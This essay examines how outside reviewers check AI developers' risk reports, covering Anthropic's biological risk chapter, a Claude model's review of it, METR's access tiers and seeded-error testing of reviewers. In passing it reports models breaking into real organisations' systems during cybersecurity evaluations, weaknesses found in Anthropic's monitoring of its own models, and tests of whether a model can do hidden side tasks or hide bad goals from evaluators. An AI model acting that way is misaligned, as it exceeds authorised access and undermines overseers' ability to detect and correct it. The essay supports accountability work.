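Anthropic has missed problems until it had a reason to search for them. Zvi describes how events at OpenAI prompted it to run a large retrospective review, through which it discovered in the summer of 2026 that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, later published a letter asking Anthropic which models, dates and kinds of evaluation were among the 141,006 runs it had examined, and whether it could affirm that the three incidents it had found were the only ones. These are good questions for any reviewer to ask, because finding three incidents in one set of runs gives little information about the runs outside it.

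### The review that Claude wrote

Anthropic included a review by one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, in the August report. The company gave the model access to internal documents, code and Slack messages, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or redacted too much of what the company knew. The model finished in 24 minutes, according to The Next Web.

The resulting text began by acknowledging that a Claude model was reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It described the draft as candid and largely faithful, but also criticised it on three points:

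- One section was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, on which the report relied, had failed repeatedly.
- Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about whether its models behave as intended, when it could have published a version without the sensitive details.

Anthropic called the criticisms fair. It said the first two would have deserved more discussion if there had been more time, and published the report anyway.

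The criticisms are useful, and no one outside the company could have made them, because they came from comparing the draft with internal records. A human reviewer would need weeks to read that much material. However, none of the three criticisms in The Next Web's account was about biological weapons.

Such a review is barely independent, because Anthropic trained the reviewer, wrote its instructions, chose what it could read and decided whether to publish the result. Because a review takes only 24 minutes, a developer could also run it 20 times with slightly different instructions and publish only the mildest version. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, and a company looking for the mildest version would be unlikely to have chosen one with these criticisms. Anthropic could remove the doubt in future by publishing the exact instructions and every run.

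The model may also share its developers' mistakes. If no internal document mentions a risk, a model that reads only those documents will probably miss it too. Claude's reviews are also least reliable when they assess whether Claude can be trusted. That objection matters less for a biological chapter, so a model's review could be a sensible first check before human experts begin.

### What outsiders can check without access

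Reviewers without confidential access can still test a developer's published reasoning. In the August report, Anthropic estimated the chance of a catastrophe from novel biological weapons by multiplying three probabilities. Zvi gives the ranges as 1% to 10% that a given well-resourced group attempts such a weapon, 1% to 10% that an attempt succeeds, and 5% to 20% per decade that someone then uses the weapon or releases it by accident. Anthropic's overall estimates run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade.

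Multiplying the three highest figures gives 0.2%, or 1 in 500, and multiplying the three lowest gives 1 in 200,000. Both results are a tenth of Anthropic's overall estimates, so the figures are consistent with ten such groups. Zvi asked how many groups Anthropic had in mind, since 20 would double the result. He also thought the figures for attempts and for use were too low, given the historical record. A reader can reconstruct this calculation and find the assumption that most needs defending without secret evidence. But judging whether 10% is a reasonable figure for an attempt might require intelligence that neither Zvi nor Anthropic has.

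The outside group that suspected weak elicitation in one of the Mythos 5.1 biology tasks also worked from public evidence. It estimated that the human participants had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, and noted that a million tokens cost $50 while a scientist with the right skills earns about $150 to $250 an hour. At those prices, two to three hours of a scientist's time costs $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times as much as the tokens. The group's estimate may be lower because the model could also use a powerful processor. Cost is a crude way to compare a person with a model, but because the group published its figures, readers can spot the difference and ask about it.

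The group recommended giving the model a larger token budget and showing how its score changed, which would be a good test. If the score stopped rising well before a million tokens, the original budget was probably adequate. If it was still rising at the end, the result understated what the model could do. Anthropic could publish a plot of score against tokens without revealing anything about the biology.

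Public critics can also challenge a premise that everyone inside the field shares. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments place too much weight on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people supposedly cannot learn from written instructions. If they are right, an evaluation could measure everything accurately and still understate the risk. Examining premises would not, however, have revealed that one employee had not answered the February survey.

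Outside access may become more important as the published evidence gets weaker. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic was less confident than before in its assessment of its strongest internal model, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Without such tests, an assessment has to rely more on surveys, interviews and expert impressions, and a summary can omit much of how the company collected them.

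### An expert quoted on the threat report

In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on people who had misused its models. It covered cases from December 2025 to August 2026, five of them biological. Andrew Weber, a senior fellow at the Council on Strategic Risks, reviewed the report before release and called the findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

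That is a strong claim about who the users were, and other experts were less sure. The biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz said that it was not possible to determine what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. To decide, he would want to know about the researcher's publications, institution and funding, and whether the country had an active weapons programme. The virologist Wain-Hobson relays these remarks from a *Science* news report in the newsletter essay *Anthropic Park 2*, and answers that in all five cases the users had tried to hide their identity and get round the safeguards, which is hardly how conscientious scientists behave. This behaviour is suspicious, but it does not show that a government was involved.

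Weber may have seen evidence that Koblentz had not, which could justify his stronger statement. But in his review before release, he might, for example, have checked the evidence connecting an account to a government, or read a finished draft to make sure it revealed nothing dangerous. Readers cannot tell from his quotation what he reviewed, and it would sound equally authoritative in either case. The endorsement would have been much more useful if Anthropic had included a sentence about what it had asked him to check.

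The threat report also made claims about uplift, which need a different kind of check. The report, Anthropic (2026), defines uplift as how much more harm people caused with AI than they would have caused without it, and considers speed, scale and depth. Real misusers have no control group, so an analyst has to imagine what they would have done without Claude. The virologist Marc Eloit, whom Wain-Hobson also quotes, had seen no example from Anthropic of something people could not have done without AI, although he thought AI made the methods accessible to more people. An expert on state weapons programmes who is good at judging who was behind an account might still be poor at judging whether the model had saved them a week or a year.

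### Three levels of access

On 15 October Anthropic announced a system of three levels for outside evaluators. Reuters describes the terms:

| | First level | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known member | SecureBio | None named | METR |
| Access | Narrow investigations | More information | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams |
| Can Anthropic veto publication? | Yes, the evaluator needs approval | No | No |
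| Redactions | Covered by the need for approval | Evaluator may challenge them publicly | Limited to narrow categories; evaluator may challenge them publicly |

Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may otherwise share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks. METR can say if it thinks a redaction is unjustified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

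This is a large improvement on the terms of the spring review. METR can now publish a critical finding without the company's consent, and its staff could use their access to internal systems to look for problems that no document mentions, such as a platform without filters. According to Zvi, one METR employee had already tested Anthropic's monitoring of its own models and found several new weaknesses, none as serious as those the company knew about. Zvi at first found this reassuring but changed his mind because it meant Anthropic already knew of worse ones.

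Under the new arrangement, METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the six reviewers' work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. This protects confidential information, but it also means fewer colleagues can catch the reviewers' mistakes.

Anthropic compares the system to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank does not choose its examiners and cannot dismiss them, whereas Anthropic invited METR. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can request an outside review of a risk report but had not done so when the August report appeared. A reviewer appointed by the trust would be less beholden to the managers who wrote the report.

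SecureBio, the biology reviewer, has the least freedom of any reviewer, even though biology is where outsiders most need to rely on one. Its access is narrow, and Anthropic can stop it from publishing. According to Clubic, Anthropic itself requires evaluators to have expertise, independence, enough access and freedom to publish. SecureBio's current terms do not include freedom to publish. There is a reasonable case for extra caution, because a careless sentence about biological weapons could do more harm than one about software. But a right to redact dangerous details would address that risk, and Anthropic already has such a right at the higher levels, where it has no veto.

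Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom once the review of the August chapter is finished. Waiting is understandable in a new relationship, but Anthropic will then be making that decision after reading what SecureBio wrote about the company. Even an honest reviewer might hesitate to include harsh criticism. Anthropic could avoid this problem by setting the new terms before it sees the findings.

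Other developers have made fewer specific commitments. OpenAI has promised a similar approach, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. But earlier that week, Reuters reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that they disclose any redactions and limits on access. Private interviews could be especially valuable, since an employee who knows about a problem may not want to mention it in front of a manager.

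METR had already tried a common arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The four companies let METR test internal models and see confidential evidence about the risk that AI agents inside the companies would act without permission. Each company received a private report. It could then decide which of its confidential evidence METR could disclose, but it had no editorial control over the public report, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

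A company could still use that power to release only its most reassuring evidence. METR guarded against this by stating at the top of the report that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Reviewers of biological evaluations could make a similar statement without revealing any biological details. If a reviewer could not make it, readers could treat its absence as a warning.

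## Measuring how many errors a review finds

A reviewer with full access and freedom to publish may still miss most of the mistakes in an assessment, and the number found does not by itself show how many were missed. A better test is to deliberately insert known mistakes, called seeded errors, into a document and measure how often reviewers find them. This method can also work for secret documents, because the public needs to see only the score.

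### Errors planted in medical papers

In 1998 Fiona Godlee and two colleagues published an experiment on reviewers for the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ). They took a paper that the journal was about to publish, inserted eight errors, and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. The 221 who responded typically found two errors. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. The researchers also hid the authors' names from some reviewers and asked some to sign their reports. Neither change affected how many errors the reviewers found, even though a signature adds a good deal to a certificate's legitimacy.

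Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, tested whether training improves peer review. They disguised three published reports of randomised trials and put nine major and five minor errors into each. They split about 600 BMJ reviewers into three groups. One group attended a day of training, another received a self-teaching package, and the third received no training. Participants reviewed the first paper before the training, the second two or three months after it, and the third after about six months. Not everyone finished, and between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on peer review and predatory publishers.

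Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30%. Training helped a little at first. On the second paper, the self-taught group found 3.14 major errors, the workshop group 2.96 and the untrained group 2.13. By the third paper, the advantage had shrunk and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for how well reviewers had done at the start.

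At the workshops, 81% of the trainees asked had expected their reviews to improve. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis of four trials with 616 reviewers, found no effect of training on review quality, though with wide uncertainty.

Credentials may not help much in choosing a reviewer. *Peer Review*, an overview of the practice, describes a 2007 study by Callaham and Tercier in which no type of formal training or experience predicted how well people reviewed. But Schroter and colleagues cite observational research that links long training in epidemiology and statistics to better reviews. Because the evidence is mixed, testing reviewers directly is safer than relying on their CVs.

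A cleared reviewer with a month and the raw data should find more errors than these volunteers, who were unpaid and spent about two hours on each paper. Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that some volunteers may have stopped looking once they had found enough errors to reject the paper. Most of the untrained reviewers correctly recommended rejecting the second paper.

But the reviewers had nine chances to find a reason for rejection. If a reviewer has a 30% chance of finding each major error, and the chances are independent, the reviewer has a 96% chance of finding at least one of the nine. A secret evaluation might contain only one material error, and the same reviewer would then have a 30% chance of finding it. A reviewer who reliably rejects papers with many errors may therefore miss the only error in a mostly sound evaluation.

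The reviewers also found some errors more often than others. They most often found biased randomisation, a fault in how the researchers had divided patients into groups. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper found this error, compared with under 40% of those who did not reject it. Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to assume that reviewers will find most major errors, particularly errors about a study's context.

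### Tests that examiners cannot recognise

The BMJ reviewers in the training trial knew they were taking part in a study, which could have made them try harder or take the work less seriously. Forensic laboratories have the same problem with the proficiency tests they must take to keep their accreditation. An outside supplier usually prepares the test, and examiners know it is a test but don't know the answer. According to *Blind testing in firearms*, these tests differ from real cases in their packaging and paperwork, researchers have criticised them as too easy, and examiners may behave differently during them. The accuracy rates from these tests may therefore be too high.

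In a blind proficiency test, an examiner receives fake evidence with a known correct answer and believes it comes from a real case. The US National Academy of Sciences recommended such tests in 2009, and the Houston Forensic Science Center has since introduced them for drugs, firearms, fingerprints and several other kinds of evidence. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* that the centre first studied how real evidence reached each section, so that the fakes would arrive the same way. The centre grew out of what *Science, evidence, law, and justice* calls a notorious public failure of justice, which gave it good reason to take quality seriously.

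A blind test sends a fake case through a laboratory's reception, analysis and reporting, so it can detect correct results that were recorded wrongly as well as errors in the examiner's analysis.

A busy crime laboratory can hide a fake case among hundreds of real ones. But an AI developer may issue only three or four risk reports a year, and a complete fake would take a lot of work to write and be easy to recognise. Hiding a few false statements in a real report is more practical.

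### Estimating how many errors remain

Suppose someone plants ten errors in a report. The reviewers find four of them, along with six genuine errors that nobody had known about. If genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers have also found about 40% of the genuine errors:

Genuine errors in the report = genuine errors found ÷ share of seeded errors found = 6 ÷ 0.4 = 15

So about nine genuine errors remain, but this estimate is very rough because a reviewer can easily be lucky or unlucky with only ten seeded errors. The 95% interval for the detection rate is roughly 12% to 74%. The report would have contained about eight genuine errors in total at 74%, and about 50 at 12%. Even finding all ten seeded errors would be compatible with a true detection rate of 69%.

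Seeding more errors would narrow the interval. If reviewers found 12 of 30, the interval would be about 23% to 59%, and if they found 40 of 100, it would be about 30% to 50%. Planting 100 errors in one report would make it absurd, but a developer could combine results from several reports if the reviewers and their working conditions stayed similar.

The estimate will be too low if planted errors are easier to find than genuine ones. If reviewers find six genuine errors and 40% of the planted ones, the estimate is 15 genuine errors, with nine remaining. But if they found only 20% of the genuine errors, there were 30 and 24 remain. False alarms make the estimate too high. If two of the six apparent errors turn out to be correct statements, the estimated total falls from 15 to ten and the number remaining falls from nine to six. Someone therefore has to check each finding before calculating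 the estimate.

If reviewers try harder because they know they are being tested, they will probably find more of both the planted and the real errors, so the estimate for that report may still be fair. But it would be a mistake to assume that they work as hard on reports without planted errors.

The other method needs two reviewers and no planted errors. It comes from ecology, where researchers use it to estimate how many fish are in a pond. They might catch eight fish, mark them and put them back, then later catch six, of which four have marks. Since two thirds of the second catch had marks, the eight marked fish are probably about two thirds of all the fish, which puts the total at about 12.

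Now suppose that one reviewer finds eight errors, another finds six, and four errors are on both lists:

Errors in the report = 8 × 6 ÷ 4 = 12

Together the reviewers found ten different errors, so there are about two that neither found. This estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the number of errors they share. If they had shared three errors instead of four, the estimated total would be 16, with five missed by both. If they had shared five, the estimated total would be fewer than ten, with probably one or none missed.

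The method assumes that the reviewers work independently and that the second is no more likely to find an error the first found than one the first missed. But some errors are easier to notice than others, so two reviewers tend to find the same ones. Their lists then overlap more than the method assumes, and the estimate is too low. In the worst case, the report contains errors that neither reviewer could have noticed. Ten more errors of this kind would leave the lists unchanged, and the estimate would still be 12 when the true number was 22.

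If the reviewers divide the work, the estimate will be too high. A biologist who reads only the biology and a statistician who reads only the statistics might find only one error in common, which would make the estimated total 48. Both therefore have to examine the whole report without comparing notes, and the developer must not correct anything until both have finished.

### AI models as error-finders

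In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and tested how many of them 12 AI reviewing systems could find. Skepthical, which the researchers had built themselves, did best in astrophysics, finding 70.6% of the errors. In machine learning, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, finding 81.1% when it had a long set of instructions. Both figures are more than twice the BMJ reviewers' detection rate, but the errors were of different kinds, so the comparison is only rough.

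Results depended heavily on the model and its instructions. Given the same one-sentence request for a referee's report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. A developer that says an AI model checked its report should therefore name the model and publish the instructions.

The systems also differed in whether they used the evidence available to them. Some of the planted errors misstated another paper's findings. Skepthical had to open the cited papers, and it caught 46.7% of these errors in astrophysics. Claude Code, an AI agent that could have downloaded the same papers, never did so and caught 26.7%. Human reviewers can also neglect evidence, so a statement that they had access to the raw data does not show that they looked at it.

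Zubeldia and colleagues also gave each system clean copies of the papers to see how often it raised false alarms. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the problems they reported were clearly false. Skepthical's figures were 2.8% in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning. Complaints about mathematics were much less reliable, and in machine learning 67% were false. Finding more errors can also mean raising more false alarms. In astrophysics, shortening the long instructions raised GPT-5.5's detection rate from 61.3% to 68.9%, but also raised the share of false alarms from 3.4% to 17.1%.

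A panel of AI models did most of the scoring. One of the researchers checked 132 of its decisions, all on one paper, and agreed with 127. In the other five, the panel credited a system with finding an error that the researcher thought it had missed, so the detection rates may be slightly too high.

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, got similar results with papers from eight fields. Their best system found 71.6% of the planted errors, and six models together found 83.3%. A commercial product, Reviewer3, found only 26.5%, but it is designed to report a few important problems rather than all of them. The benchmark did not measure false alarms. When the researchers offered one system to the public, users disliked 283 of its comments, and about 39% of those seemed to be false alarms.

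In one comparison, human reviewers wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about a paper as a whole, such as comments on its scope or novelty. A person may therefore be more likely than a model to notice that a report has left out an entire route to harm, although neither study tested this.

False alarms become a bigger problem when real errors are rare. Suppose a report has 1,000 references, 20 of them fabricated, and a tool catches 90% of the fabricated ones but wrongly flags 10% of the others. It will produce 18 correct warnings and 98 false ones. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for AI tools that check references, shows that the share of false warnings can be even higher. At the same 2% rate of fabrication, a tool can catch most of the fabricated references and still be wrong in more than 19 of every 20 warnings. Cleared experts, who have little time to spare, would have to read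 all those warnings.

The astrophysics results can also test the two-reviewer estimate, because the true number of errors is known. Of the 177 planted errors, Skepthical found 125 and Claude Code, with its long instructions, found 108. The published correlation between their results (0.27) implies that both found about 87 of the same errors. The formula then gives a total of about 155 errors, including nine that neither found, when the true number that neither found was about 31. The estimate therefore left out more than two thirds of these errors, even though the two sets of results were only weakly related. The shortfall could easily be larger for two human experts with the same training.

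### A seeded test for a secret biological evaluation

Neither the report's authors nor its reviewers should plant the errors. The authors would benefit from a high detection rate, so they might choose errors that are easy to find. It would be better to use two or three outsiders, including a biologist and a statistician, who work under the same clearance or nondisclosure agreement as the reviewers. An employee who did not help write the report could confirm that each planted statement is wrong and would matter if it were true.

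The team could plant two mistakes of each of the five kinds. It would not need to alter the technical biology, because each mistake concerns a number, a comparison or a gap in coverage.

| Kind of mistake | What the team changes in the reviewers' copy | What could give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Removes the model's later attempts from the logs and lowers its score to match | The logs show only one or two attempts at each task |
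| Too small a sample | Deletes the margin of error and describes the result as certain | The number of participants |
| Wrong comparison group | Replaces the experts' average score with the novices' | The records of who took the test |
| Misreported result | Swaps two scores | The graders' original marks |
| Omitted risk pathway | Removes one platform from the list of systems covered | The company's own inventory of its systems |

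Some of the errors should be visible in the report itself, and others only when a reviewer compares it with the underlying records. About half should make the model look safer than it is and half more dangerous, because reviewers may be less critical of results they like. In an experiment by Emerson and colleagues, reviewers read one of two versions of an invented study with identical methods. Those who read the version reporting no effect found more errors and rated the methods lower than those who read the version reporting a positive effect.

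Before the review starts, the team gives a sealed list of the planted errors to someone outside the company. Otherwise a developer could dismiss an embarrassing real error by claiming it was planted.

The false statements must never reach anyone who is deciding whether to release a model, so the developer keeps two versions of the report. Only the reviewers receive the version with the planted errors, and the managers and officials who make decisions use the original. After the reviewers submit their findings, the holder of the list tells them which errors were planted. The reviewers then get the original report and check that their conclusions still hold before they sign anything. If a planted error makes reviewers think there is an immediate danger, the holder can tell them at once that it was planted.

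The published result could be short and contain no biology: "The reviewers found four of the ten planted errors and missed six, including both omissions. They also found six genuine errors, five of which the developer has corrected, and raised three false alarms." It should come with the interval for the detection rate and a description of what the reviewers could see. The developer should also promise before the test to publish the score whatever it is, because publishing only good scores would mislead readers in the same way as publishing only favourable reviews.

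A seeded test mainly measures discovery, the first step in DeAngelo's account of audit quality. Planted errors don't embarrass any manager, so nobody will press the reviewer to leave them out. Andersen could have done well on such a test and still approved Enron's accounts. Whoever holds the list of planted errors can measure reporting separately, by comparing the genuine errors the reviewers submitted with those in the published review.

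### Objections to planting errors

Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. The BMJ reviewers found about a third of the major errors planted in their papers, whereas 260 readers of another published clinical trial report missed 95% of its 39 discrepancies, according to the NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review*. Those discrepancies were real contradictions, though many may have been too small for anyone to care about.

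The evidence from AI models is less clear. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports a test on 26 mathematics and computer science papers that contained 29 genuine errors in equations or proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of them, while the best model in the original benchmark had found 21.1%. With long instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 45.2% of the mathematical errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted in astrophysics papers and 62.2% of those in machine learning papers. The planted errors were therefore not obviously easier to find, although the genuine ones came from retracted papers and may have been unusually easy to notice.

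The best seeded errors would be adapted from real ones, such as the missing survey answer that Anthropic counted as a "no" or the platforms that ran for eleven months without filters. The team would need to change enough details that reviewers would not recognise them. A developer should still treat the share of seeded errors that reviewers find as an upper limit on the share of real errors they would find. A low score on easy errors is strong evidence that a review is weak, but a high score is only mild evidence that it is strong.

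Omissions are harder to imitate because a team can delete only risks that the developer has already considered, not ones that nobody has thought of. To find omissions, two groups of cleared experts could each list the possible routes to harm before reading the report. Any serious route that is on either list but missing from the report is a finding. The same arithmetic as for two reviewers, applied to the overlap between the lists, also gives a rough minimum for the number of routes that both groups missed.

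Deceiving reviewers could damage their trust in the developer, especially if they spend days on an invented problem. Reviewers should therefore agree in advance that any report may contain planted errors. This need not spoil the test, because Godlee's experiment found no significant difference in performance between reviewers who knew they were taking part in a study and those who did not. A greater danger is that somebody leaks the seeded report and the public believes a false statement in it. The developer could use the sealed list to prove which statements were false, but only after some confusion, so every page of the reviewers' copy should carry a mark that identifies it.

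Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary health care at Oxford, objected more broadly in Times Higher Education that artificial studies of peer review remove the process from its social context and tend to confirm what their designers already believed. She is right that reviewers do more than find mistakes. A seeded test has to use errors with a definite correct answer, so it cannot measure how well a reviewer judges how much weight to give the red-teamers' impressions in a CB-2 decision. The published score should not be presented as a measure of that judgment.

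Experts are also scarce, and those who plant errors could have spent that time reviewing. Developers can reduce the time needed by testing one chapter at a time. An AI model inside the company's own systems could also draft the errors. Drafting errors with AI cost Zubeldia and colleagues 87 cents in fees for all the astrophysics papers and about $40 for the machine-learning ones. An expert would still have to check the drafts. When Nguyen and colleagues examined 40 of their own AI-written errors, they judged 33 to be valid, five to be ambiguous and two not to be errors.

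AI reviewers are much easier to test than human experts. A developer that uses a model to review its risk reports, as Anthropic did in August, could give the model dozens of copies of a report, each with a few different errors inserted, and measure its detection rate fairly precisely within days. Human experts cannot read the same report dozens of times, so collecting enough results to score them will take years, and the early scores will have very wide uncertainty intervals.

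## Tests for telling whether a review examines the analysis

Until reviewers publish scores from seeded tests, readers have to judge a review by other signs. Seven questions cover most of what a reader would want to know, and a reviewer can answer all of them in public without revealing any biology:

1. Could the reviewer recompute the result from the data?
2. Did the reviewer state the scope, including what they did not see?
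3. Could the reviewer look for evidence that nobody had offered?
4. Has this reviewer ever withheld approval?
5. Did the assessment change because of the review?
6. Can the public read the disagreements?
7. Does anyone know the reviewer's detection rate?

Good answers make a certificate more informative, but a reviewer could have excellent access and still miss the one mistake that matters.

### A trial with 24 people missing

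Suppose a developer secretly recruits 160 novices to attempt a laboratory task. It gives 80 of them an AI model, while the other 80 have only the internet. Twelve people (15%) succeed with AI and eight (10%) succeed without it.

Twenty people in the AI group and 24 in the internet group dropped out, and none of them had succeeded. The analyst leaves the 24 out of the internet group's total but forgets to leave the 20 out of the AI group's. The internet group's rate becomes 8 out of 56, or 14.3%. The report compares this with the AI group's 15% and says that AI made "no difference".

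An analyst could reasonably count the dropouts or exclude them, as long as the same rule applied to both groups. The AI group is ahead under either rule. The gap almost disappears only when the analyst counts dropouts in one group and excludes them in the other.

| How the analyst treats dropouts | With AI | Without AI | Ratio | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts them in both groups | 15% | 10% | 1.5 | 0.65 to 3.5 |
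| Leaves them out of both groups | 20% | 14.3% | 1.4 | 0.62 to 3.2 |
| Leaves them out of the internet group only | 15% | 14.3% | 1.05 | 0.46 to 2.4 |

All three intervals include 1, so the trial is too small to show whether AI helped, and "no difference" would be a bad summary even of the correct figures. The mistake matters most at the top of the interval. If the developer's threshold is an uplift of 2.8 times, as Anthropic's was for its planning trial, the mistaken figures seem to rule out an uplift that the correct figures leave possible. The error is therefore material, even though it came from a single careless filter in a spreadsheet.

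Someone who reads only the summary can't tell that the analyst left people out if the summary just says "no difference". If it also gives the percentages and group sizes, an alert reader might notice that 14.3% of 80 is 11.4 people. The reader would then know that people had been left out, but not how many, because 8 successes out of 56 and 11 out of 77 both come to 14.3%. In the first case 24 people would be missing, and in the second only three.

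A reader of the full report would catch the mistake if the report gave the number of people counted in each group. But if it stated only that the analyst "excluded participants who did not complete the trial", most readers would assume that this applied to both groups. Reporting standards can help by requiring developers to print these numbers, but the STREAM standard, by McCaslin and colleagues, has so far concentrated on question benchmarks, where dropout does not arise.

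A reviewer with the data would probably notice the 24 missing recruits, depending on which file the developer provided. The reviewer could use the original list of recruits to count 80 people in each group and find the missing ones within minutes. With the analyst's spreadsheet, which has only 136 rows, the reviewer would get 15% and 14.3% and could truthfully certify that the result was reproducible. A careful reviewer might still wonder why one group was so much smaller.

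### What the reviewer could see

Recomputing a result is a good sign that a review examined the analysis only if the reviewer starts from the earliest records, such as the list of recruits, the model's logs and the graders' original marks. A certificate stating only that an expert "reviewed the findings" fails this test. Even a perfect recalculation can be falsely reassuring, because it checks only the arithmetic and would not reveal a design flaw such as weak elicitation.

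A good statement of scope lists the claims the reviewer examined, the documents they read, and anything they requested but did not receive. METR's 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might undermine work it was given, is a useful example. METR separated the public evidence from the non-public and tried to mark each place where private information had affected its opinion. It assessed each of Anthropic's five redactions and found them all reasonable, though it thought Anthropic could have published part of one with little downside. METR also said it had not checked whether Anthropic should have published the other information it shared with METR privately.

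The statement "Independently reviewed by experts" fails the scope test. But an honest, detailed statement can also mislead, because reviewers can list only the gaps they know about. A reviewer of Anthropic's February risk report could have described its scope accurately without mentioning the human feedback platforms, where the biological filters had been off for months.

Readers may also apply a finding beyond its scope. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this an abstraction error, in which an audit is right about the part of a company it examined but wrong about the company's overall risk. For example, an auditor might find that a developer controls its best-known product well but never see a riskier version the developer built for one customer.

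Reviewers can find evidence that nobody offered only if they choose their own samples of the logs, interview staff they pick themselves, or at least get answers to questions the developer did not expect. A reviewer who reads only the folder the developer prepared fails this test. METR's sabotage review fell in between. METR asked Anthropic for clarification or more information on over two dozen points, and some of the answers were not in the report. For example, Anthropic had used an AI model to scan its training tasks for ones that might reward a model for seeking power. METR learned that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, though people at Anthropic had done a basic check of those.

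METR also learned of methodological problems in one set of experiments, which tested whether the model could carry out hidden side tasks without attracting attention. The model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported. METR therefore became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments. This was a sensible reaction that a reader of the public report would have had no basis for.

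However, staff can answer only from what they know, and permission to look around helps only if the reviewer uses it. A reviewer should therefore report what they opened as well as what they could have opened.

### What came of the review

A reviewer who has publicly refused a certificate, or rejected a developer's argument, has shown that approval is not automatic. An unbroken series of approvals is a worse sign, but only a long series is very informative. The lenient reviewer described earlier certifies 94% of all assessments and the strict one 78%. Three approvals in a row hardly distinguish them, because the chance is 83% for the lenient reviewer and 47% for the strict one. Ten in a row distinguish them better, with chances of 54% and 8%.

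This test can be unfair to a reviewer whose clients all do excellent work. It can also make developers look better than they should, because they may have hidden the refusals. METR used "critical issue" to mean any objection serious enough to make it reject a main conclusion, and it had none to the sabotage report. But it withheld approval from Anthropic's argument about automated research that spring.

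If a review changed the assessment, readers should be able to see what changed by comparing dated versions, because they can't learn this from a line thanking the reviewers for their helpful comments. METR sent Anthropic its draft of the sabotage review on 25 February, and Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March. METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones, and published both versions of its review with a list of the differences. It also promised a further update if the public report changed in a way that affected its opinions.

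Changes to the text can make a review look more effective than it was, and a sound assessment may need none. One test measured whether Opus 4.6 could misbehave rarely enough to escape notice. Anthropic originally wrote that it got so little out of the model in this test that it had no confidence in the results. METR wanted to know the score. Anthropic told METR privately that it was low, then added information to the revised report, and METR removed its objection. The revision made the report clearer but the test no more informative. It also came weeks after Opus 4.6's public release, too late to affect the decision to release the model.

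Published disagreements let readers see what the reviewer objected to and how much each objection mattered. METR graded every objection by severity and gave a separate verdict on each main claim. For example, it was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests. A joint statement containing only the points both sides accept would fail this test.

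A long list of small objections can make a review look more critical than it was, and a developer with a veto may have kept serious objections out. During Anthropic's publication check, METR reworded one minor objection to reveal less about how the company had trained the model, and told readers about the change. Reviewers can also be wrong, as the bioterrorism committee may have been about the epidemic model, so readers need the developer's reply as well.

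Only a measured detection rate answers the main question directly. A statement that the reviewers found 12 of 30 seeded errors would pass if it included the uncertainty interval and the review conditions, but a count of 12 errors without the total would not. Even a measured rate can mislead if readers apply it beyond the conditions in which it was measured. A rate from a team with a month and the raw data would not apply to the same team with a week and a summary.

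Developers who know which questions readers ask can also arrange good answers. A developer could offer raw data to a reviewer who has no time to open it, or leave an obvious mistake in a draft for the reviewer to correct. Brundage and colleagues have a similar worry about auditing standards and cite Goodhart's law, the observation that people who have to meet a target will work on the target instead of what it was meant to measure. A developer would find it harder to stage a seeded test run by outsiders.

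### What existing standards ask for

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group, wrote in a technical report that third-party assessments may help to "confirm or build confidence in safety claims". This phrase mixes two different effects, since an assessment could build confidence in the invented trial without confirming anything.

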